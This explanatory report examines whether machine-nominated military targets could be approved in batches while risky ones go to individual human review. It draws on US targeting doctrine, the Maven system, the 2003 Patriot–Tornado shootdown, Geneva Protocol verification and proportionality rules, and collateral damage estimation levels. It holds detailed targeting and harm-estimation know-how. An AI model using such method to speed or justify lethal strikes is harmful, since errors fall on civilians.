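# Risk-tiered review of machine-nominated targets: which are approved in batches and which go to a person one by one

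## Nominations, batch approval and escalation: the basic terms and process

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, set priorities among the possible targets and match a weapon or another response to each. Analysts, planners and lawyers prepare the choices, and commanders make them. Much of the preparation now uses decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not release weapons. Such a system can put forward more targets in a day than a staff can examine one at a time.

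One answer is to sort the targets by risk. A commander would approve in batches the kinds that look safe, and a person would individually examine any target that is near civilians or a protected site or whose identification is uncertain. No public document describes the complete scheme. Parts of it appear in published doctrine, and the rest is a proposal.

Three principles of the law of armed conflict apply to every attack, whatever software helped find the target. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, fighters and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

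### One nomination, from detection to attack

The main public account of the US process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for operations in which several services fight together. An older briefing, the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), fills in some of the steps. In an invented example of the sequence, a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in pictures) marks a truck-mounted rocket launcher in a satellite image.

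The mark becomes a nomination when the software or an analyst proposes the launcher for approval as a target. During target development, which follows, analysts open an electronic folder and record what the object is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the launcher joins a list of candidates.

At this point the commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet the candidate by checking that the object has the function recorded in its folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterisation or may also have a civilian use. They advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and divert attention from the risky cases. US doctrine thus already allocates one kind of scrutiny by risk. Targets that skip vetting still go through the other checks.

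A board then validates the launcher as a target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a command's orders on when its units may use force). Validated targets go onto a target list, sometimes with restrictions on how forces may attack them.

Planners then choose a weapon and carry out a collateral damage estimation (CDE), the standard procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects near a target. The Joint Staff reduced it to five questions:

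- Can the attacker positively identify the object?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or method spare them and still do the job?
- If not, how many civilians would the attack kill or injure?
- Would that harm be excessive, and does the decision need to go to a higher level of command?

Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that the object is what the nomination claims. The Joint Staff set it at "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target, but did not give a percentage.

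The fifth question leads to the engagement authority, the commander who can approve an attack of a given kind. According to the Joint Staff, the rules of engagement assign that power based on the result of the estimate and the type of target. A command may also set a casualty cut-off value, an expected number of civilian casualties above which an attack needs higher approval. The most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that a number alone must not be the basis for authorising a strike or passing the decision upwards, which is relevant to any automatic sorting.

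For a planned attack, the launcher is then weighed against other targets for a place on a prioritised list. The commander approves the draft list, approves it with changes or rejects it. Once the list is approved, units receive their orders. Before attacking, they confirm that the target was correctly identified and still matters.

A person decides at each of these stages: on the quality of the folder, on validation, on the weapon and the estimate, on the list, and on the order to strike. Only list approval covers many targets with one decision, and by then each target has its own folder and has been validated individually.

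Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the Pentagon's targeting software, gave a different count from the doctrine's in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The people building the system she studied in 2023 and 2024 saw humans at six points in their decision loop. Computers were replacing humans at three, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. Commanders kept the final decision to strike. Manson did not list the six points in the interview, so they are hard to match to the doctrine's stages.

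### Planned and time-critical targets

US doctrine divides targeting by the time available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners already know about and have scheduled for attack or hold ready. Dynamic targeting covers those that appear, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The staff can deal with the launcher in its turn on the target list if it sits in a known depot, but if it drives out to fire, they have to act while it is still in view.

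The dynamic sequence has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staffs locate and identify the object, keep it under observation, validate it, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval, often doing several of these at once. The legal requirements stay the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that analysts may know less about a dynamic target when it is attacked. Coordination and approval can be even shorter when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon.

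Commanders make up for the lost time by deciding more beforehand. They issue priorities, identification criteria and a statement of how much risk they will accept, and they may designate some targets or sets of targets as time-sensitive. They therefore make part of the judgment in an order written before anyone has seen the particular object. Batch approval would extend that practice.

### The Maven Smart System and the pace of targeting

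The US military's main decision-support system for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, it puts satellite images, drone video, signals intelligence and other feeds on a single map. Manson counted 179 data sources in one command's version in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user can check the label, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, let analysts ask questions in plain English and search thousands of detections for patterns.

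The saving in labour appears to be large. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Exercises do not reproduce the confusion of war, so the comparison is better evidence about staffing than about accuracy.

Figures for output are less precise. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These figures measure capacity, not how many targets people examined, rejected or attacked. CSIS reports a fivefold increase in targeting speed, citing an anonymous official in Manson's book. GZERO Media also drew on Manson, so the two accounts probably rest on the same reporting.

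The US war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said American forces struck more than 1,000 sites in the first 24 hours, according to a report carried by WHMI. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but Manson told Hendrix that the total need not be due to AI. General Michael Kurilla, who led the command until 2025, said the system built there could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* for CNN. Strikes slowed after the first day. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) gives the command's total for the first month as more than 12,300 targets, or roughly 400 a day.

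From the opening day comes a widely repeatable figure of 86 seconds per target. An essay in War on the Rocks reached it by spreading a thousand strikes over twenty-four hours. It is an average over the clock, and nobody timed a review. Staffs work in parallel, so the time available for each nomination depends on how many people are reviewing:

time per nomination = reviewers on duty × 86,400 seconds ÷ nominations per day

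Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each nomination at 1,000 a day, and just under six at 5,000. They would have less time if several people had to look at each nomination. These figures also exclude work done before the war. US commands keep target databases in peacetime, and staffs may have examined many of the first day's targets weeks or months earlier. The 86-second figure best fits a single commander who approves every strike personally, since one person must consider them one at a time.

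Reviewers may not use the time they have to check a target. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an initially sceptical army artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, reported second hand, but it describes a formal one-by-one process that in practice comes close to bulk approval.

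### The hybrid as a decision flow

According to Kurilla, the limit on operations in Afghanistan around 2010 was the ability to gather and analyse data. Lyngaas reported that as the data grew, more people were needed to review and approve the targets. Supporters of a hybrid of batch and one-by-one approval would focus reviewers' limited time on the targets where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians.

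In batch approval, a person approves many nominations with one decision, without examining each one. In individual review, a person examines the evidence for a single nomination before it can be approved. A target class is a group of possible targets that share a description, such as artillery pieces in the open. The routing rule is the full set of criteria that determines whether a nomination goes to batch approval or individual review. A trigger is any one of those criteria that sends a nomination to individual review. Nominations left for batch approval form the batch group, and those sent to individual review form the escalated group.

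In its simplest form the flow would run as follows.

1. A nomination arrives with a location, a target class and, if a model made the identification, a confidence score, which is the model's number for how likely its own identification is to be right.
2. If civilians are likely to be within reach of the weapon's effects, the nomination goes to individual review.
3. If the location is close to a place on the no-strike list, the register of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other sites protected from attack, it goes to individual review.
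4. If the confidence score is below a set threshold, or the intelligence sources disagree, it goes to individual review.
5. If no trigger applies and the commander has opened that target class to batch approval, the nomination joins the batch group. Otherwise a person reviews it.
6. The engagement authority approves the batch group with one decision and decides on each escalated nomination separately.

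One trigger is enough to send a nomination to a reviewer. The rocket launcher alone in the desert, with a high confidence score, would go into the batch, but the same launcher parked behind a clinic would go to a reviewer. A nomination of the clinic itself should not reach the reviewer, because under US doctrine an object on the no-strike list is not a target.

How much time this saves depends on how many nominations meet a trigger. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers and 5,000 nominations, if batch approval takes no reviewer time and one nomination in ten goes to individual review, each of those gets about 58 minutes instead of six. If six in ten do, each gets less than ten. In a city, with civilians and protected sites throughout, most nominations would probably meet a trigger, so the scheme would save the least time where careful review matters most. A command short of reviewers would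 then have a reason to loosen the triggers.

### Which parts exist

| Part of the hybrid | Status |
|---|---|
| One approval for a whole list of targets | Published US doctrine, but only after separate validation of each target |
| Extra scrutiny for riskier targets | Published US doctrine, as optional vetting |
| Higher approval where expected civilian harm is greater | Published US doctrine |
| No-strike list and a standard for positive identification | Published US doctrine |
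| Batch approval of nominations that nobody has examined singly | Proposal; the published US targeting process has no such step |
| One routing rule that combines the three triggers | Proposal |
| A confidence score that decides who reviews a nomination | Proposal |

The proposal differs most from the documented process in its handling of the collateral damage estimate. The Joint Staff described an estimate for every target, in accordance with the rules of engagement. A batch scheme could still meet that standard if software or analysts ran the estimate before targets were sorted. If the scheme skipped the estimate for classes of target presumed safe, it would drop a check that US forces have described as standard.

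More sources call for a new kind of oversight than offer a design for one. The essay in War on the Rocks argues that existing review cannot keep up with this tempo and suggests using AI to challenge targeting recommendations before a commander acts on them. It does not propose batch approval, but US policy leaves room for it. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Lyngaas notes that "appropriate" remains open to interpretation. Congressional Democrats have pressed the Pentagon on whether AI contributed to a US strike that hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026, and in May that was still unclear.

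Outsiders also cannot check current practice in detail. The armed services' shared manual for time-critical targeting, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. A command could be approving some targets in batches under rules the public has never seen.

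## Approving a whole class of targets at once

A commander can approve a whole class of targets by signing a description, such as "towed artillery in open country, more than a kilometre from any building". That one signature advances every nomination that fits the description. How safe this is depends on how reliably an analyst or a program can tell whether a particular object fits, and on what the commander meant by calling the class low-risk.

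A batch can be closed or open, depending on whether its targets have already been nominated when the commander approves it. A closed batch is a list of nominations, each with a location and some evidence, even if nobody has looked at the evidence. An open batch is a standing permission to attack whatever fits a description over the next day or week, including objects that no sensor has found yet. Under US doctrine, commanders can designate sets of time-sensitive targets in advance, which is close to an open batch, but staffs still have to validate each target when it appears.

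### Physical type, function and status

A class of targets can be defined by physical type, such as "mobile rocket launcher". It can also be defined by function, such as "lorry carrying ammunition to the front", which covers a lorry only while it is loaded. A third kind of class is defined by a person's status, such as "member of armed group X", which applies even while he eats or sleeps.

A type is the easiest of these to verify and a status the hardest, because less of what determines status is visible. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates two kinds of evidence. Legally determinative features make a person or object a lawful target, while proxy features tend to occur alongside them. For example, soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform is a proxy for that membership,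 usually a very good one.

When a class is a physical type, a clear picture can be almost enough to confirm a target. A rocket launcher is military by its nature, so the main task is to recognise it and rule out decoys, wrecks and lorries with a similar outline. Some types are easier to confirm than others. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses two Israeli weapons as models. The Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto radars, compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars. The hostile emission it detects is also what defines the class. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, learns what a type of target looks like and matches that against its camera image. The learned features are proxies, so the reliability of the match depends on how closely they correspond to the actual type of target.

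A target's function takes longer to establish. To know that a lorry is carrying ammunition, somebody has to see it being loaded or infer its cargo from its route and the vehicles around it. The finding also goes out of date when the function changes. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere, even though the building may look the same.

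Where fighters wear no uniform, their status may not be visible, and software has to combine weak proxies, such as membership of a chat group or frequent changes of phone. In an illustration by Wolf, a person who shows all ten weak indicators has a 90% probability of belonging to the armed group, and a person who shows only eight has a 70% probability. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, discusses press reports that the Israeli military used one such system, Lavender, to pick out suspected members of armed groups. Status classes also have exceptions. The law protects medical personnel and fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but a database built on phone records would not show that someone had surrendered.

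### Three meanings of "low-risk"

A staff could call a class of targets low-risk because few civilians are near them, because the identification is unlikely to be wrong, or because the targets have little military value. A routing rule that does not specify which of these definitions applies will put the wrong cases into the batch.

The number of civilians nearby depends on the place, the hour and the weapon. A road that is empty at three in the morning may be full at eight. So "artillery pieces" cannot be a low-risk class in this sense unless the description also specifies their location and the time of the attack.

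The chance of a wrong identification depends on the evidence, and a wrong identification can also make the estimate of civilian harm too low. An estimate of civilians near a target normally leaves out the people in the target, on the assumption that they are fighters. Suppose software nominates a lorry on an empty desert road as an ammunition carrier, and the estimate of civilian harm is zero because nobody else is nearby. If the lorry is actually carrying fruit, the attack kills a civilian driver.

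A target's military value concerns what the enemy loses if it is struck. NATO doctrine, as Sari summarises it, distinguishes high-value, high-payoff and time-sensitive targets, and a busy staff has good reason to give those to its best analysts. The remaining targets would then tend to be approved in batches. This is a sensible use of staff time, since striking or missing one more lorry changes little. But low-value targets can need closer review than high-value ones to protect civilians, because proportionality allows less civilian harm when the military advantage is smaller.

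In a hypothetical case, software nominates a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city and a fuel lorry that the enemy can replace by evening. Each stands beside an occupied house, and planners expect an attack on either one to kill two civilians. Destroying the launcher may save dozens of lives, so a commander could reasonably decide that two deaths would not be excessive. The same two deaths would be very hard to justify for the lorry. A commander can compare the two cases even though the law sets no exchange rate between civilian lives and military advantage.

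The lorry also leaves less room for error. If the estimate of civilian harm for the launcher should have been three instead of two, the decision would probably stand. The decision on the lorry may depend entirely on whether anyone is in the house. A low-value target with civilians in reach therefore needs a more exact estimate than a high-value one, but it would not get one under a rule that treats low value as low risk. Low value is a sound reason for batch approval only where the staff has good grounds for expecting no civilian harm.

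### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Armed forces have long used a form of class approval against incoming missiles. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, detects and engages airborne threats without an operator's input during the engagement. Sari notes that forces have mainly used such systems against targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. An incoming missile looks like a low-risk target because it has nobody on board and seems hard to mistake for anything else. The second assumption failed in 2003, when a British aircraft was lost after being mistaken for a missile.

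The Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. A ballistic missile falls along a steep, very fast path that no aircraft flies, so its radar track largely identifies it. Hostile, friendly and civilian aircraft can all fly the same path, so crews also depend on identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic challenge to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A Patriot battery can launch by itself or wait for an operator's command. Launching by itself suits ballistic missiles because they leave so little time. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, doesn't fit well into either category because it has no crew but can approach like a descending aircraft.

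The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, describes what happened when the system classified an aircraft as a missile. It does not compare launch procedures for ballistic missiles and aircraft.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen that indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track met every criterion for the class, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself, so the crew launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

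The board listed eight contributory factors. The first was the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them, in the board's words, "very broad". A Tornado on a normal descent to its base met them. The board considered that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and reflected the known threat from Iraq. Another factor was the rules of engagement, which were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, repeated both findings to the House of Commons and said that no single cause was to blame.

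The Ministry of Defence's other findings help explain why no one caught the error that the broad description produced. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats, with too little on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery was also operating "autonomously", a term that here refers to its lack of its own voice and data links to battalion headquarters, not to automatic firing. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They therefore lacked wider information about the airspace that might have helped them recognise the track as friendly.

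IFF failed on both sides. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. The system treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a fault in a friendly aircraft counted as evidence against it. Any class description that relies on a missing signal, such as "no civilian markings" or "no phone activity", carries the same danger.

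A crew examined this track individually and followed their rules, so the case does not show that reviewing targets one at a time would have prevented the accident. According to FlightGlobal, a separate US Central Command report also found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defence" under existing procedures. They could check whether the track met the criteria, but they had neither the time nor the information to judge whether the criteria suited Kuwait that night. The criteria were not the only cause, since the board concluded that a working IFF reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement by itself.

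Batch approval of nominated targets is less risky than this in some ways and riskier in another. A staff approving attacks on parked launchers does not believe a missile is about to hit it, and can test its description beforehand against friendly and civilian objects in the area. But an error in the description would apply to every object that shared the misleading feature, not just to one aircraft, and the attacks might be over before anyone compared them.

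### What one approval can verify

The main rules on planning an attack are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 57(2)(a)(i) places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to confirm that the targets are military and that no rule in the Protocol forbids attacking them. The quoted phrase may cover whoever wrote the class description. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but states recognise the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds them whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

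Wolf defines a class of target as persons or objects that an armed force has collectively qualified as military objectives. As an example from existing practice, Wolf points to some rules of engagement under which commanders declare the members of an armed group hostile, and soldiers may then attack a member as soon as they have positively identified him. The declaration settles the legal question for the group, but someone must still establish that each person targeted belongs to it.

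Sari makes the same point about objects. He argues that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't tell an attacker whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry, which is the question Article 57 addresses. He cites the treaty's reference to "the objectives to be attacked" and drafts going back to 1958 that required planners to identify the particular objective. He also cites the Danish, Norwegian and US military manuals, which all direct attackers to confirm the specific person or object, and two cases from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the case on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the tribunal looked for credible intelligence on the specific target and found none. In a later case, its appeals judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place.

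He divides verification into four parts. His article is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, so the right-hand column below applies his analysis to batch approval by analogy.

| Part of verification | Can one decision settle it for the class? |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about the target | No. Sensors or analysts must supply it for each object. |
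| Assessing how reliable the information is | In part. A staff can test a sensor or model in advance, but a particular image may still be old or obscured. |
| Deciding whether the target is legally a military objective | Yes for equipment that is military by nature. For a function or a status, only as long as the facts hold. |
| Confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one verified | No. |

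Wolf reaches a compatible result by examining where errors can occur in the process. A force can wrongly qualify a whole class, choose a poor method of sorting people and objects into it, rely on misleading features, misapply those features, or attack the wrong place. He holds that the duty to take feasible precautions covers all these stages, since a failure at any of them can kill civilians. In one of his examples, planners gather careful evidence that a factory is a military objective, then order the pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby. The planners' careful evidence does not protect people in those civilian factories. Similarly, a commander who examines only the class description does not guard against errors at later stages.

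Neither Sari nor the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats human review of each target as an absolute requirement. Sari argues that Article 57 binds the people who plan or decide on attacks but leaves open what tools they use, so software could verify a target if it met the standard the law sets for humans. The ICRC disagrees. In a 2026 paper that Sari discusses, it accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but holds that people must assess in context whether an attack is lawful. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC wants users to make that judgment before they activate it, and wants the judgment to cover every strike the weapon might make in its area and period of operation.

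Sari objects that users cannot verify a target that nobody has found yet, so the duty to verify must continue after activation, and the weapon has to perform part of it. He says the ICRC's view, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

His objection applies in full to an open batch, where the commander signs before some of the targets exist. It does not apply to a closed batch, because each nomination already has a location and evidence that a person could read, so the commander cannot claim there was nothing to verify. Even Sari, whose reading is more permissive, concludes that the duty requires human involvement where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, other things being equal. If the attack is twelve hours away and an analyst is free, a command would need a reason for not having the analyst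 check the evidence.

### Doubt about a single target

Article 50(1) requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a narrower presumption for objects, which covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. This presumption matters a great deal for a class such as "buildings in use as command posts", but has little bearing on an artillery piece.

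States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that the British manual gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain expect reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out speculation. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information, a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Sari thinks the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a misidentification, rather than being set at a single threshold.

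All of these standards apply to a particular person or object, so an average for the batch cannot satisfy them. If 100 nominated buildings have an average probability of 95% of being correctly identified, each could be at 95%, or 90 could be practically certain and ten at 50%. Those ten would fail even the Norwegian test, but a commander who sees only the average cannot tell whether the batch includes such cases.

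Software could pick out the ten. Sari argues that a machine applies the presumption if it holds back whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set threshold, as long as a reasonable commander would accept that threshold. By analogy, a trigger for uncertain identification could help a batch scheme apply the presumption, but only if the machine's stated confidence corresponded to its actual error rate.

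### Proportionality for the strike and for the batch

Article 51(5)(b) contains the proportionality rule and classifies an attack that breaks it as indiscriminate. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires planners to refrain from launching such an attack. These rules are difficult to apply to a batch of targets because it is hard to decide what counts as the attack.

One reading is that proportionality must be judged separately for each strike. According to Sari, nobody can estimate the harm or the advantage without knowing the nature, function, location and surroundings of the actual target. The ICRC's 2026 paper likewise counts each engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack. On this reading, a judgment about "artillery" in general would come too early to be a judgment on proportionality.

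Another reading is that military advantage should be judged across the whole operation. When they ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and several other states declared that the advantage is the one they expect from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. This is reasonable, since destroying one supply lorry achieves almost nothing, but destroying every lorry behind an offensive may stop it. The declarations fit a coordinated operation of several strikes, but they are harder to apply to a month of attacks on everything of one type that an enemy owns, wherever it turns up.

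Judging a batch by its total expected civilian deaths can also hide an unacceptable strike. Suppose a batch contains 40 launchers. Thirty-nine stand in open desert, where no civilian deaths are expected, and one stands against a block of flats, where an attack would probably kill 12 people. A commander might accept 12 deaths for destroying 40 launchers, even though all 12 would result from the strike on a single launcher.

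The Protocol offers a way to resolve this without settling what an attack is. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Leaving out the launcher beside the flats would remove a fortieth of the targets and all the expected deaths. It is hard to see how planners could keep it in the batch unless it matters much more than the other targets or they can attack it more safely. Article 57(3) also favours leaving it out. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, it must select the one likely to put civilians in least danger. The members of a target class are often interchangeable in this sense.

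Article 51(5)(a) also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. Approving several precise strikes with one signature is not such a bombardment, but the rule shows how little the drafters allowed targets to be combined where civilians live among them.

Planners can add up the advantage across strikes more freely than the harm. A commander could approve 40 strikes with one decision and still comply with the proportionality rule, if somebody had estimated the harm from each strike and the routing rule had removed those whose harm was too great for the advantage. Without the separate estimates, the commander would have no harm figure to weigh against the advantage.

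### When class approval is easiest to defend

Class-wide approval is best suited to equipment that has no civilian use and stays in place, such as dug-in guns or a radar on a remote hill, when the approval lasts only hours and is based on recent images. The type of equipment settles most of the legal question. A short approval leaves less time for the situation to change, and recent images show whether the object is still there and whether anyone has moved in next to it.

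The legal argument for not examining every such target rests on feasibility. Wolf takes this to mean weighing the civilian harm a precaution would prevent against its military drawbacks, including delay, extra staff and targets that escape. In his example, a precaution halves the error rates of two systems, one in which 20% of classifications are false and one in which 1% are. For 1,000 nominations, the precaution would prevent 100 wrong classifications in the first system and five in the second. If checking each nomination would occupy a staff for days, a commander has a much stronger case for skipping the checks with the second system.

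Five wrong classifications could still mean five attacks on civilians. A force can show that individual checks would gain little only if it has measured its error rate on this class, in this terrain and against this enemy. Wolf considers measuring that rate the first precaution to take. The Patriot's criteria were not this specific, since they covered missiles from around the world and nobody had fitted them to Iraq. Wolf adds that limits on what is feasible do not excuse an attack too inaccurate to distinguish civilians from fighters.

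The case for batch approval also weakens with time. Sari describes verification as a duty that continues until the attack begins. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil that duty, and the ICRC considers instructions issued in advance insufficient on their own. If 200 guns are approved in the morning, a person or system must therefore recheck any gun that a crew will attack at midnight. Batch approval may postpone the work it saves at the approval stage until just before the strike.

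A single signature can also make human involvement look greater than it is. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, some states have worried that a person who rubber-stamps machine-proposed targets could keep a system outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Sari considers the concern valid. The June 2026 negotiating text excludes a system from that definition when the people planning or deciding on an attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". A closed batch might qualify as such a group even if nobody had opened the folder for any target in it.

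The hybrid scheme answers some of these objections. One of Sari's options for autonomous weapons is to program them to break off as soon as they detect a risk to civilians, which avoids any attack that would need a proportionality judgment. A routing rule would do something similar before the attack, but would send doubtful cases to a reviewer instead of abandoning them. Sari warns that his option would severely limit what the weapons could do, and that avoiding harm to every civilian object is harder than avoiding harm to civilians. Batch approval would be limited in the same way. Open country may be empty of people and still contain wells, power lines and barns, so a rule that covered any civilian object within the weapon's effects would send many of the apparently easy targets to individual review.

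## Collateral damage estimation levels as a routing rule

US forces already sort targets by danger to civilians through collateral damage estimation (CDE). Each estimate ends in a short label, such as "CDE 1 Low" or "CDE 5 High", that a program could easily read. A staff that wanted nearby civilians to trigger individual review instead of batch approval would probably start with those labels, although no public document describes a force using them this way.

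The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), instruction CJCSI 3160.01B. The Pentagon wrote it for restricted circulation and later released it. It developed from the Joint Chiefs' 2009 document of the same title, which replaced a 2007 manual. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) lists schools in Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands, and one run by NATO, that teach the method with American course material.

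The method has five levels, which roughly follow the five questions described earlier. Level 1 deals with identification and civilians within range, levels 2 to 4 with the choice of weapon, and level 5 with casualties and the need for higher approval. The commander still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

### Drawing the hazard area

Much of collateral damage estimation is measuring distances on an image. The collateral effects radius is the distance from an explosion at which the risk to civilians falls to a level the US military accepts. An analyst draws that radius around the aimpoint, or around the outline of a larger target, and the space inside is the collateral hazard area. The analyst then looks for houses, schools, tents, power lines and other civilian objects within it.

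The radius combines the reach of the warhead's most dangerous effect with an allowance for missing. A weapon can miss because it lands away from its aimpoint (delivery error) or because the target's recorded coordinates are slightly wrong (target-location error). Each error is expressed as the radius of a circle that should contain the true point 90% of the time. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

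total error = √(delivery error² + target-location error²)

If the delivery error is 6 metres and the target-location error is 8 metres, the combined error is 10 metres. The formula accounts for a slight error in the position of a correctly identified target, but not for an attack on the wrong building.

The accepted risk depends on the level. At levels 1 to 3, a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform must have less than a 10% chance of a wound serious enough to need treatment at a medical facility. At level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building. Nearby buildings must therefore suffer less than 1% "fractional structural damage" from the blast.

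A strike rated low therefore still carries some risk. Suppose a commander approves 100 strikes in a batch, and one person is standing just outside the hazard area of each. All 100 strikes could be rated low, yet together they could seriously injure up to ten people. The number would usually be smaller, because the published radii are rounded up and most people would be further away. But the accepted risk applies to each strike separately, and the method does not limit the total for a batch.

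### Low and high results

At each level, the analyst checks whether the hazard area contains any civilian objects. If it doesn't, the result is low and the analysis stops. If it does, the result is high, and the analyst normally goes on to the next level, which uses a more exact radius and tighter limits on the weapon.

| Level | What the analyst examines | What a low result permits |
|---|---|---|
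| 1 | Everything within one large radius that covers nearly all conventional US weapons | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The area endangered by guided weapons as a group | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | The area endangered by a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius, used as specified |
| 4 | The effect of the blast on the types of building nearby | A specified weapon, usually fuzed to explode underground or inside the target |
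| 5 | The expected number of civilian casualties | The weapon already analysed, sometimes only by day or by night |

Some assessments skip levels. Unguided weapons have no level 2. A target with both a military and a civilian use, such as a power station, always needs a level 5 casualty estimate. So does a target with an outdoor gathering place, such as a park or stadium, inside the level 3 hazard area.

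The nearest thing in the US method to a formal low-risk class is "CDE 1 Low". The Joint Chiefs of Staff give that label only when all of these conditions hold:

- The force has positively identified the target.
- The target has no civilian use.
- An attack would not release a chemical, biological or radiological plume or cause a serious environmental hazard.
- The level 1 hazard area contains no civilian objects and no human shields, other than people who have volunteered to act as shields.

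Limiting batch approval to CDE 1 Low targets would be fairly cautious. But somebody has to check that each target meets the conditions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex part of the method. Its eight steps include confirming the identification, outlining the target on an image, checking the rules of engagement and searching the hazard area for anything civilian. If people do this work, they have examined each nomination before it enters the batch, so batch approval saves only the commander's time. It saves the analysts' time only if software does much of level 1.

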